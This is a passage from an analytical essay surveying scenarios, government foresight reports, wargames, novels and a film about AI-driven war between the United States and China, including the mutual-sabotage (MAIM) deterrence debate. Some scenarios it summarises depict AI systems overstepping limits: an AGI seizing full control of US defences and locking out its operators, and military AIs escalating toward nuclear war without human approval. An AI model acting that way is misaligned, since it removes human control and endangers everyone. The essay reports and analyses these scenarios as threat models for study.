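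They also can't keep the arrangement forever. Alexander points out that the last nuclear arms treaty between America and Russia ran into trouble over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that chips and algorithms will improve until a small hidden laboratory could build a dangerous AI. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause AI development when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use these AIs to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Around 2040, once everyone is confident the AIs are trustworthy, the AIs get the final say over nuclear weapons, while humans still make ordinary policy. If the AIs really were trustworthy, this would end the danger of one government attacking another. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world adopted Plan A.

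### Would both sides want the deal?

Friedman's main objection is that the United States and China would struggle to agree on terms. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would probably find those concessions unacceptable. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Mowshowitz agrees that an acceptable compromise will be hard to find, but points out that many past agreements looked impossible until governments needed them badly enough.

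This is a harder problem than the one in Fearon's model, where both sides lose by fighting. The alternative to Plan A is more racing, and a country that expects to win may see little harm in that. America would have a reason to accept a tie only if its leaders thought winning was dangerous too. In interview highlights published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gives two reasons to think it is. A nuclear weapon is very unlikely to turn on its owner, but AI probably would under current conditions. A president could also use superintelligence to take over the country, which would be very hard to do with nuclear weapons.

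The deal could weaken even if all its partners support it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for detailing how to make compute visible but including no procedures for making decisions. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how this might go wrong, with an Indian company finding a training method that makes its AI slightly smarter and publishing too little about it. By the time a small, overworked American agency has raised the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. No catastrophe has occurred, and no president wants to threaten war over a worrying test result.

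### Sabotage, shutdown and war in the other plans

*AI 2040* also sketches four alternatives. Plan B is to fight China, Plan C is to spend America's lead on safety, Plan D is to race, and Plan S is to shut down advanced AI development.

Plan B comes closest to war. The President puts American AI under one national project and declares that no rival may reach superintelligence first. America begins with cyberattacks on data centres and chipmaking equipment, and later moves to physical strikes. By 2031 analysts expect China to reach superintelligence within the year anyway. The President can then either go to war or remove the remaining limits on America's own AIs and let them take over. The authors would advise him to reject both and look for a better plan, but by then the sabotage has destroyed most of the trust that a deal would need. Plan B has much the same aim as *Situational Awareness*,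 to keep America safely ahead, and it shows what this might require if China refuses to fall behind.

Plan S has more support among readers who think Plan A is too risky. One commenter on the announcement proposed destroying the chip factories and their machines, so that if the agreement broke down, the race would take 10–20 years to resume. The reply was that 100,000 hidden chips would give a cheat little advantage in Plan A, where everyone has far more, but might be decisive if nobody else had any. The commenter answered that hidden chips would probably wear out in about five years, and that a secret superintelligence could do less harm in a world without robot factories to seize. The choice between the plans therefore depends partly on whether a cheat gains more from being the only one with chips or from taking over a highly automated economy.

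### Futures in which the race loses its urgency

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They listed the main uncertainties about AI, worked out which outcomes could go together and built a story around each combination. They aimed to help governments prepare for several futures rather than rely on one.

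In one of the five scenarios, AI progress levels off. Businesses find that most uses of AI need customisation, security reviews and staff training. Geopolitical tension and economic uncertainty lead private investors to stop funding huge new training sites. In AI 2027, geopolitical tension speeds up the race because governments provide money and compute. If AI progress levelled off, the main reason to attack over AI would disappear, although China would still claim Taiwan. Progress has not levelled off since the scenarios appeared in July 2025, which makes this one much less useful as a guide to the next few years.

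Under Fearon's theory, a continuing race wouldn't have to end in war either. If two countries kept pace and could see each other's strength clearly, neither would have to fear falling behind or risk misjudging the other's strength. A fast and secret race would meet neither condition.

### Why similar premises lead to different endings

Adding companies to the race has some benefits, but adding countries mostly adds danger. In the four-way race, American companies rush their AIs to market to raise money, and one AI's faulty software update kills four hospital patients. The deaths help to alert the public and Congress months before the crisis, though one reader doubted that four deaths would change anything and guessed that it would take about 10,000. Having more companies also makes it more likely that one of them builds a loyal AI. Each extra country is another government that might attack,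 and a treaty between Washington and Beijing might not stop it from doing so.

The four-way race depends more on the speed of AI progress than on the date. Its author thinks much the same events could happen in 2030 or 2035, provided that AI still improved very quickly once it took over research. If progress were slower, a lead of a few months would matter less and governments would have longer to negotiate.

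The outcome also depends on which dangers governments see, not just on whether they see them in time. Plans A and B both begin with an alarmed American president. In Plan B the President mainly fears Chinese superintelligence and tries to stop it by force, while in Plan A the President also fears American superintelligence and so has something to offer China.

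## Government and military foresight

Governments write scenarios too, mostly to test their own plans. A ministry deciding what to buy or regulate needs to know whether its plan would still work if AI progress slowed, or if Washington stopped sharing its best models with allies. Several contrasting futures are more useful for this than a single likely one. Official scenarios therefore cover much more than war, and the civilian ones mention it only briefly. Military institutions have published two far more detailed stories about war between America and China, both by individual writers.

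### How officials build scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) began as preparation for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The Office's staff consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. They gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which produced

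2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

possible worlds. They then removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update published in June, sets out these steps and adds a sixth uncertainty, the effect on jobs.

The experts voted for variety, not likelihood, so giving each world a 20% chance would be a mistake. The Office gives no odds. It also leaves out possible British government actions so that officials can test a policy in each world and see where it fails. The 2023 set included no pleasant futures because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action. The absence of such futures is therefore poor evidence of what the experts expected to happen.

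### Global Trends and the end of its authors' office

The US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range analysis for American policymakers, published its last set of scenarios, *Global Trends 2040*, in 2021. The report starts from slow-moving forces in population, environment, economics and technology. It then considers how these might combine with other pressures on societies, states and the international system, and ends with five possible worlds. AI is a small part of the report, as one of several technologies.

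The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* describes five possible worlds. In three of them, rivalry between the United States and China largely defines international politics. The United States leads a revival of democracy in one, China leads without dominating in another, and both countries prosper in a divided world in the third. In the other two, severe global shocks overshadow the rivalry. None of the five scenarios centers on an AI race or on a war between the two countries.

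The Council wrote *Global Trends* for policymakers early in each administration, according to the foreword, which Value Match reposted as *CIA Global Trends A More Contested World 2040*. A new edition was due in 2025. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was closing the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the report, as part of large cuts to her office. Her office said that the draft of the new edition broke analytic standards and promoted a political agenda at odds with the President's priorities. The closure ended the United States' best-known official programme of long-range scenarios just as AI was becoming central to the country's rivalry with China.

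### War in the British scenarios

None of the British scenarios from 2023 scored above 3 out of 5 for cooperation between countries, but the summaries do not mention war. Two of the five scenarios in the 2026 update include conflict, which relates to AI differently in each.

In "Open Frontier", a conflict in East Asia and export controls restrict the supply of chips after 2028. AI progress slows, and freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best private ones. Many companies and countries then compete near the frontier of AI. The scenario doesn't name the combatants or explain how the conflict began.

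In "Take-Off", advances in AI make war more likely. From 2029 the best systems outperform experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, partly because AI has automated AI research. A partnership between the American government and leading companies controls these systems, and China, which has nationalised its AI industry, is close behind. Even a small lead could leave a rival "blind and defenceless" against cyberattack, so governments take greater risks to avoid falling behind for good. They also have less time to think, because AI speeds up military decisions and attacks are hard to attribute. This resembles the situation in *AI 2027*, but the Government Office for Science describes the danger of war without depicting one.

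The other three scenarios are calmer. In "Slow Burn", states often attack each other with AI-enabled cyberweapons, but AI also improves defences enough to prevent serious escalation. In "Augmented Growth", international rules keep humans in charge of most military uses of AI, although governments suspect each other of cheating. In "Transformation Economy", cooperation is as poor as in "Take-Off", but the harm to Britain is mostly economic, because Britain depends on two American companies for its AI.

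The Office's evidence annex states that the world increasingly depends on Taiwan for its chips, but the "Take-Off" scenario refers only to "wider uncertainty about regional security dynamics in strategically sensitive areas". The Office doesn't explain this wording, though diplomatic caution is the most likely reason. The vagueness makes the scenario less useful, because an official who wants to test a plan for losing Taiwan's chips has to invent the details.

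The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) looks ahead to 2055, on the premise that "predicting the future is impossible". It identifies six drivers of change and 22 trends, then describes five routes to a future world order. In one of them, the UK Defence Journal reported, Russia wins its war in Ukraine and China becomes the leading power. The ministry considers full-scale conflict with worldwide effects plausible and links it to geopolitical tension in general. Growing dependence on AI is one of the 22 trends, alongside ageing populations, extreme weather and the growing role of private companies in space. Another is the intensifying contest between states, and between companies, for a technological edge.

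### The Air Force's war of 2035

In April 2026 the LeMay Center, which develops US Air Force doctrine, held a three-day wargame about a conflict in the Indo-Pacific in 2035. The center's *AFD35 Wargaming* (2026) explains that the game was unclassified so that experts from companies and universities could take part. P. W. Singer and August Cole supplied the background. Their *Setting the Stage* (2026) tells the story through conversations between a fictional officer, Josh Haup, and a military chatbot.

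The story opens in 2030, when Haup is drafting a speech for the head of the Air Force. He wants it to end with a promise that the Air Force can still guarantee American air superiority, even close to China. The chatbot replies that this will be impossible if current trends continue, and recommends a different ending.

War breaks out five years later, over the Philippines. The Chinese military relies on a "digital twin", a computer model meant to mirror the real situation. The model wrongly forecasts an American pre-emptive attack, so China attacks first. Its cyberattacks corrupt the system America uses to plan deployments and help shut down American airspace. By the fifth day, missiles have damaged the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* so badly that it can't launch aircraft, and China is enforcing a no-fly zone over the southern Philippines. On the sixth day, American intelligence expects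 a missile strike on Guam within 24 hours, and the Air Force has to plan to hit the Chinese forces first.

By day eleven, America has struck military targets on the Chinese mainland, and China has promised to retaliate against the United States itself. Possible targets include data centres in California and hydroelectric plants in the western states. According to the chatbot, there is no sign that China is preparing to fire ballistic missiles at the continental United States. The story ends there, and neither side has won or used a nuclear weapon.

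In RAND's terms, both sides attack pre-emptively, because each thinks an attack is imminent. Nobody is trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. A bad AI forecast helps start the war, and AI then writes malware, guides drones and produces fake intelligence documents. It may also be unreliable for the Americans. When Haup asks the chatbot whether the Chinese can read his conversation or have tampered with its training data, it can't give him a definite answer.

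The bad forecast is the most interesting part of the story for anyone studying how wars begin, but Singer and Cole give it only a sentence, repeated with small changes at the start of each episode. They don't explain why the model failed, whether any Chinese officer doubted it, or whether Washington could have reassured Beijing in time. All five episodes written for the players take place after the war has begun, so the game could test how the Air Force might fight such a war, but hardly whether anyone could have prevented it.

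In the wargame described in the LeMay Center's *AFD35 Wargame Pressure-Tests Tomorrow's Doctrine*, teams divided a limited budget among AI and automation, new materials, biotechnology, robotics and quantum technology, then had to fight with what they had bought. In the supply episode, they set up their defences and dispersed their aircraft, and the game jumped forward in time to show the consequences. A seemingly excellent strike force could still fail if its team had spent too little on protecting bases or moving supplies. Players also argued about which decisions to leave to machines and how to control escalation when AI leaves the two sides minutes instead of days to signal their intentions. The LeMay Center reports these as open questions and doesn't disclose who won.

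### The Marine Corps University Press timeline

The story in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) contains a faster and much stranger war. In this scenario, OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026. Some AI companies sue to prevent a government takeover, but the Supreme Court allows it because the technology threatens civilisation. In 2027 the government uses emergency powers to seize OpenAI's AGI and similar systems. China announces its own AGI the same year, built by stealing and reverse-engineering American work.

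For the next three years both countries prosper while they prepare for war. By 2030 America's AGI has designed defences that can neutralise any incoming missile, and insists that only it can protect the country from China's. On 27 May it takes full control of American defences. Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI concludes that an attack is almost certain and launches a worldwide response. The two systems destroy each other without directly harming people, but they ruin nearly all advanced technology and leave humanity living as it did in the seventeenth century.

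The trigger makes sense in Fearon's terms. If no missile could reach America, it would no longer have to fear Chinese retaliation, and no American promise of restraint could replace that deterrent. The speed is harder to believe, since China would presumably have noticed a missile shield before the day America's AGI took control of it.

Zweibelson ends with another story, also set in 2030. China announces AGI and prepares to take Taiwan. Almost overnight, 80% of Taiwan's people lose the will to resist, and most of those unaffected rarely use computers or social media. Russia, far behind in the race and unable to catch up through theft, explodes four nuclear devices in orbit and claims that it was about to be attacked. Every satellite in low and middle orbit is lost within two days. America and its allies then bring an AGI defence system online and promise that humans will make all the major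 decisions, but a week later its operators are locked out.

Between the stories, Zweibelson argues that a rival might launch a nuclear first strike on a country that is about to build AGI, because the country is vulnerable only for the short period before it can use the AGI. He thinks AGI may be the only emerging threat that could justify such a strike "for some societies and groups". For America and its allies, he recommends milder measures, including export controls, sanctions and tighter secrecy.

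A first strike of this kind would require very good timing, and Zweibelson gives reasons to doubt that anyone could manage it. He quotes the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who say that nobody knows how advanced an AI would have to be to become uncontrollable. He also notes that AGI projects give off no radiation and might be hard to find if they needed less computing power than expected. A government that struck too early could start a nuclear war over a project that was going to fail. His own first story doesn't support the argument either, because China responds with theft instead of an attack during the months when only America has AGI.

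### What official authorship changes

Official forecasters can get help that few independent ones can. The National Intelligence Council commissioned studies from RAND, the Economist Intelligence Unit and others for *Global Trends 2040*, according to its *GT 2040 Acknowledgements*. Official work also reaches decision-makers. British departments have used the AI scenarios to test policies, and *Global Strategic Trends* has informed national security strategies and defence reviews since 2003, so an official scenario can affect what a country buys even if few outsiders read it.

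Officials have to be careful about what they publish. They can be frank about allies. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) expects America's global role to become "less predictable" and its forces to shift away from Europe, and in "Take-Off" Britain gets the best American models only after a delay of several months. Officials are much more reluctant to describe a war over Taiwan or give a probability for one. Singer and Cole can deny the United States air superiority because everyone knows that they are writing fiction. Official foresight also needs the approval of the government it serves, as the Strategic Futures Group discovered.

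These scenarios are all British or American, and they show China almost entirely from outside. They describe it stealing technology, nationalising companies and misreading American intentions, but include very little about what its leaders fear. This omission matters because whether a losing power attacks, bargains or waits depends largely on its leaders' fears.

The longer-range documents and most of the British AI scenarios treat AI as one capability among many. AI becomes a reason for war in "Take-Off" and in Zweibelson's article. Both assume that AI will soon surpass human experts and that a short lead could be decisive. The other documents therefore differ from *AI 2027* mainly on how far and how fast AI will improve, and much less on how governments would behave if it improved that much.

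Defence planners may still give too little weight to the fast case because of how they combine scenarios. For *Future Operating Environments 2040*, the UK Ministry of Defence compared five future worlds and sorted its findings into three groups: "good bets", which appear in all five worlds; "probable bets", which appear in many; and unlikely events with very large effects. The ministry advises planners to address the good bets directly, and either to make contingency plans for the unlikely events or to knowingly accept the risk. This is a sensible way to choose equipment that will be useful in almost any future. But how often something appears depends on which worlds the ministry chose, and a war over superintelligence would never be a good bet if only one of them contained superintelligence.

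## Novels and films about AI war

A novelist can spend a whole book on an unlikely war that defence planners can leave to a contingency plan. P. W. Singer and August Cole, who wrote the Air Force's story about 2035, did this in 2015 with *Ghost Fleet*, a thriller about a Chinese attack on the United States. They call their method useful fiction, or fictional intelligence. A retired American admiral, working with a co-author, and a retired Australian general have since written similar novels.

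These books and one short film mostly tell one of two stories about how computers could turn a crisis into a disaster. In one, a country loses its computers and has to fight without the information they provided. In the other, both countries' computers keep working and react to each other faster than people can follow.

### How useful fiction works

In *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, Cole and Singer give rules that separate their method from ordinary science fiction. Every technology must already exist or be in development, and the story should take place no more than a generation or two in the future. Characters should behave as real people in their jobs would, and plans should go wrong. Writers should research the story as they would non-fiction and list their sources, as the novel *Ghost Fleet* does in its endnotes.

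The endnotes in *Ghost Fleet* seem to have helped. In one anecdote its authors tell, an admiral yawned in a meeting because the novel had kept him awake. It had frightened him partly because an endnote showed that a disaster affecting his own programme was not purely invented. A colleague said he would look into it, and an investigation eventually followed.

Evidence that a novel's weapons are realistic doesn't show that its plot is. An endnote can show that a saboteur could tamper with microchips, but not that China would start a war by doing it.

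Armed forces now commission this kind of fiction regularly. *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* (Singer and Cole, 2025) counts more than 60 partners, including every American military service. Singer's list *Useful Fiction* includes a June 2026 story for US Special Operations Command. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission feared that nobody would act on its 182-page report, so it opened the report with a short story about a congressional staffer after huge cyberattacks on Washington. France hired about ten science fiction specialists between 2020 and 2023 to imagine threats up to 2060. In one of their scenarios, according to *The Chinese Space Aircraft Carrier*, a conflict between companies on the Moon led to nuclear war.

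Singer told Defense One (2026), which now runs a monthly column by him and Cole, that the stories are "not predictions, but tools". Commissioned stories can still contain bad news. In the Air Force's story, for example, the chatbot rules out American air superiority. But Singer and Cole wrote their latest novel, *Task Force Talon*, for the US Army, partly to teach Army doctrine, and that purpose probably leaves less room to show the doctrine failing.

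### Blinding the other side

In Singer and Cole's novel *Ghost Fleet*, the Directorate, a council of military officers and tycoons, has replaced the Chinese Communist Party and attacks the United States first. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* describes how China disables American communications satellites, neutralises the Navy's nuclear submarines and uses infected microchips to get inside American weapons. China then attacks Pearl Harbor and occupies Hawaii. The Americans fight back with old warships and low-tech insurgents. Singer and Cole say the war neither starts nor ends well for the United States.

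Ten years later, Singer and Cole listed the "Ghost Fleet moments" that had come true. China and Russia had closer military ties, and an eccentric billionaire obsessed with space had become involved in American national security. They also cited Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns, as evidence that American networks were still badly exposed. They wished they had written more about disinformation and political division inside America.

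Most of this is a list of successes that the authors chose, so it can't show how often they were right. In the novel, the Communist Party no longer governs China and Hawaii is invaded, but neither has happened. The hacking campaigns support the novel's claim that American networks are vulnerable, but not its claim that an enemy could disable most of the armed forces at once.

*2034* (2021) is a novel by Elliot Ackerman and the retired admiral James Stavridis. According to Caleb Nelson's *Book Review*, three American destroyers in the South China Sea come across a burning Chinese fishing boat, and a party goes aboard to help. China has secretly invented a system that can take control of any computer within a certain distance. It uses the system to shut down the ships' computers, then asks for the boat back. When the Americans refuse to leave, China sinks two of the destroyers.

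Washington sends in the whole Seventh Fleet, and China uses the same technology to sink 37 of its 40 ships. The President then orders a nuclear attack on the city of Zhanjiang, which apparently kills 10 million people. China destroys San Diego and Galveston. India brokers a peace while American aircraft are heading for three more Chinese cities, but one pilot can't be recalled and destroys Shanghai, killing another 30 million.

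This is close to Fearon's first explanation of war, in which leaders misjudge each other because they hide their strength. The Americans would hardly have sent the fleet if they had known what China could do to it. But China couldn't prove what its weapon did without helping the Americans find a defence. Secret cyberweapons may therefore do almost nothing to prevent a war, even if they are very useful in fighting one.

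The novel's main predictions can't be judged until 2034, but one of its assumptions soon looked doubtful. In the story, India is strong enough to impose peace partly because the coronavirus pandemic affected it only lightly. Nelson found this much more plausible when he read the book in March 2021 than when he reviewed it in May. He also thinks the book fails to convey the human cost of the war, which was the authors' stated purpose, because the bombs hardly affect the main characters' lives.

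### A war full of robots

AI appears throughout Mick Ryan's *White Sun War* (2023), but it doesn't start the war or completely blind one side. Ryan, a retired major general in the Australian Army, has China invade Taiwan in 2028. The first wave is made up of autonomous machines that gather into swarms, attack and scatter before Chinese soldiers land. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, one American cavalry unit has about 100 robots for every soldier. AI helps its captain understand the enemy's attack and avoid hitting her own side, until the two forces are so mixed together that no technology can tell them apart. The defenders eventually use deception and several other advantages to wreck Chinese command and control on the island.

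Ryan had studied the war in Ukraine and used its lessons in the novel, so the fact that much of this resembles that war isn't a successful prediction. He continues to argue in ChinaTalk's *War* that superweapons don't win wars and that battlefield surveillance has limits.

A review by the Modern War Institute at West Point asks whether democracies would go to war more readily if robots took most of the losses. The novel leaves this open, but Fearon's model suggests how it might matter. In the earlier example, the stronger state had an 80% chance of winning, and the possible deals gave it 70–90% of the prize. If robots halved each side's cost of fighting to 5% of the prize, the range would shrink to

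80% − 5% = 75% to 80% + 5% = 85%.

A deal would still exist, but negotiators who misjudged each other's strength would be more likely to miss it.

### Ninety-three minutes

*Artificial Escalation* (2023) is a short film by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI. Nobody in the film plans a war. By 2032, the United States and China have both built AI into their military command systems, including the nuclear ones. They did it to give commanders better intelligence and more time to decide, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'Artificial Escalation'* (2023). The Future of Life Institute's backstory to the film describes the consequences almost minute by minute.

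At 2:18 a.m. Mountain Time, a faulty Chinese drone strays into Taiwanese airspace. Taiwan shoots it down, choosing from a list of options offered by the American AI system TLDR. China responds by testing an AI hacking tool on Taiwan's network. The tool's designers have discouraged it from entering nuclear command systems but haven't made it impossible, and it breaks into the American one.

TLDR raises the alert level of American missile defences, which it can do without human approval. The Chinese AI treats this as a sign that America is about to strike first, because Chinese experts taught it that missile defences would be among the first things America got ready. In fact, American planners intend to ready them late, to avoid alarming China. Each system now counts the other's precautions as further evidence of an attack. At 2:43 a Chinese underwater drone, ordered to follow an American nuclear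 submarine more closely, blows itself up to avoid capture and accidentally sinks the submarine.

The American President answers with a cyberattack that disables 176 Chinese nuclear warheads. Taiwan fires 34 conventional cruise missiles of a type that can also carry nuclear warheads. China takes the two attacks for a first strike and launches 376 nuclear warheads at 3:51, and the United States fires back four minutes later. Several hundred million people die in the first week, and nearly eight billion starve in the famine that follows.

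The Future of Life Institute stresses that everything has sped up and commanders have little time to understand what is happening. This is much truer of the 25 minutes before the submarine sinks than of the 68 minutes after. The National Security Council then has time for a furious debate, and the cruise missiles take at least half an hour to reach their targets. That is long enough to tell Beijing that the missiles aren't nuclear, but the two governments have no channel that either would trust.

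They had also made the crisis more dangerous years earlier. China had dropped its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and adopted a policy of launching as soon as it detected an attack. America had armed Taiwan with the ambiguous missiles and refused to let anyone inspect them. A trusted hotline and an inspection agreement might have prevented this war even with the AI in place. The title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* would suit the second half of the backstory.

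In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement wouldn't have saved anyone in the film, because the AIs mislead the humans who make the decision rather than making it themselves.

The film's assumption that both armed forces will depend heavily on AI looks stronger than it did in 2023. Liu, in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, describes a commentary in the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily that called the American and Israeli campaign against Iran the first to use AI in every stage of operations, from analysing intelligence and choosing targets to assessing the results. The commentary also urged China's forces to adopt AI faster. Only a crisis between two forces that both rely on AI would test the film's predictions about escalation.

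### The novels of 2024 to 2026

Ackerman and Stavridis have moved further from a war between America and China with each book. In *2054* (2024), the danger is mostly inside the United States, which Publishers Weekly describes as close to civil war. The President collapses during a speech and dies, and people suspect someone killed him by editing his genes remotely. The technology behind his death may mean someone is approaching the "Singularity", when human and machine minds merge. Kirkus Reviews calls the race to reach it the century's new existential threat.

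In *2084* (2026), America and China begin as allies. Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil want to resettle most of their people in the north because climate change has ruined life near the equator. When talks fail, they attack the United States. An AI called Beginner's Mind, run from India, plans their whole war. But at a crucial moment the Indonesian commander changes the AI's planned feint because he better understands how the enemy will read it. Later, a human source provides information that the AI could not have anticipated. Joe Zacks, a former CIA officer, welcomes this in his review, *War, Climate, and AI Collide in "2084"*.

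Human judgement also beats or corrects technology in *White Sun War*, and Singer and Cole intended *Ghost Fleet* as a warning against trusting technology too much. These novels are weak evidence that human commanders will remain important, because a thriller needs heroes whose decisions matter, and it would be hard to write one in which the AI planned everything correctly and the officers obeyed. The writers may still be right, and some of them have fought in wars.

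Max Harms, who thought *AI 2027* underrated China, published the spy novel *Red Heart* in 2025. The novel is set inside a Chinese AGI project, according to *A review of Red Heart, the new AI alignment novel* (2025), which a friend of Harms wrote. That setting makes it closer to the race that worries AI forecasters than the military thrillers are.

In Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese novelist describes his seven-book series about AI, *Carbon–Iron War*. He began it in 2011, and it runs to more than 1.5 million characters. The title suggests a war between people and machines rather than between countries. Nearly all the science fiction he knew was Western, and it took him years to learn to imagine Chinese people in such stories.

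In *人工智能时代的科幻创作* ("Science Fiction in the Age of AI"), published in Science and Technology Daily, the novelist Chen Qiufan (2025) urges Chinese writers to seek "narrative sovereignty" amid global competition over technology. He argues that their fiction can give decision-makers other ways to think about AI. One of the works he praises is *The Wandering Earth 2*, a 2023 film in which the nuclear powers pool their arsenals to destroy the Moon before it hits the Earth.

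### What fiction does to its readers

Singer and Cole say that more than 75 military and government organisations invited them to discuss the lessons of their novel *Ghost Fleet*, that it prompted several investigations, and that the US Navy named a $3.6 billion programme for unmanned ships after it. The programme's name is weaker evidence of the novel's influence than it seems, because the nickname is older than the book. The old warships in the novel come from what its publicity page calls the Navy's "Ghost Fleet".

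The main academic study is *Synthetic Experiences* (2017), by J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave. It examines how fictional stories mix with factual knowledge and crowd it out, as the editor of the journal that published it explains in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018). Cole and Singer approvingly quote its suggestion that *Ghost Fleet* "may be more effective at converting readers than conventionally presented arguments". This plausibly explains the book's success, but it doesn't measure how many officers changed their minds or whether their new views were more accurate.

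If Daniel and Musgrave are right, readers of *Ghost Fleet* could absorb its invented attack on Hawaii along with its carefully sourced details about microchips, and later forget which was which. The Danish scholar Anders Engberg-Pedersen, quoted in *The war and the future, fictional or not* (2022), thinks the novel builds up an image of the enemy, as earlier war literature did with the French. A Chinese officer who reviewed it for a military college thought it was meant to justify an American build-up for a war with China. Singer and Cole reject that reading, but it shows how a warning to one side can look like a threat to the other. This is part of the wider charge that war scenarios help to cause wars.

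The number of fictional wars is not evidence of how likely a real one is, because writers need a war for their plots. *2034* would have had no story if the Americans had handed back the fishing boat. Fiction is more useful for finding particular misunderstandings, such as the one about missile defences in *Artificial Escalation*. Before a crisis, American officials could ask their Chinese counterparts how they would interpret a missile-defence alert.

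## The argument from mutual sabotage

In the film *Artificial Escalation*, each side's AI mistakes the other's precautions for an attack. Some strategists think governments should instead tell rivals plainly which AI projects they would sabotage, so that nobody dares to start one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

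Suppose one country is about to build superintelligence alone. If it loses control of the AI, every other country is in danger. If it keeps control, it could develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear arms. The rivals' survival is at risk either way, so they would rather disable the project than wait to see which happens. Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped that a comfortable American lead would bring China to accept a deal. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, China would not let America get that far ahead.

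A rival would start by spying and then covertly interfere with training. If the project continued, the rival could move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other government a chance to stop before the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that today's AI projects are easy targets because they need billions of dollars of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

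Several measures are meant to keep this from turning into a war. Governments would discuss which projects they could not accept and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and avoid protecting them in ways a rival might find alarming. They would let each other inspect what the chips were doing. Each country would therefore leave its own AI exposed on purpose, much as the two governments do in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

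### A description and a recommendation

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper blurred the claim that rivals already can and will sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence with the claim that they should preserve this situation. A defender of MAIM, replying under their post, agreed that the paper could have been clearer. He thought that today's large projects are vulnerable by luck, and that governments should preserve this vulnerability even if companies learn to train AI at smaller, hidden or better-protected sites. The recommendation therefore matters most if rivals would otherwise lose the ability to sabotage each other.

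By August 2026, analysts in Washington were discussing what carrying out the threat would involve. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considered how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. According to the Chinese outlet Kankan News, which presented the report as proof of American malice, Stokes urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence they would need to strike the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI. Wilkins (2026) put the idea in a headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes called such strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, as the French site Developpez.com noted in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. His report is evidence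 that some American analysts are considering such strikes, but not that either government has adopted the policy.

Someone could also accept the description but reject the recommendation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that the choice between MAIM and trying to win the race depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help researchers make AI safe, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one under American dominance. A government that wanted MAIM would put its data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, while one that preferred to race would protect its data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Research on verification would help in both cases.

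### Three premises

Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the descriptive claim into three premises. He assumes America is ahead and China is the saboteur, though the argument would also work with the roles reversed. The first premise is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence. The second is that China therefore sabotages American AI, and the third is that America then backs down rather than risk a world war.

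He is about 70% confident that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would no longer be a great power. Chinese spies would probably notice an intelligence explosion that took months or years. They might miss a much faster one, and a much slower one might never give America a decisive advantage. One reason for doubt is that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon before China reacted. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

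Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics who doubt that governments would see the danger in time. They point out that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on foreign technology and prepare cyberattacks, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. That is a good reason to expect China to have the information and the tools. But its leaders would still have to believe a forecast about superintelligence strongly enough to risk a war over it, and so far they don't seem to. Michael Mazarr writes in a RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model.

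Delaney gives a 60% chance that China, if it expected to lose its power, would carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. The main reason to expect such sabotage is Fearon's commitment problem. Delaney considers one remedy, building American AIs that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block any attempt to create a successor without that rule. The US government might not want to accept such a strict constraint.

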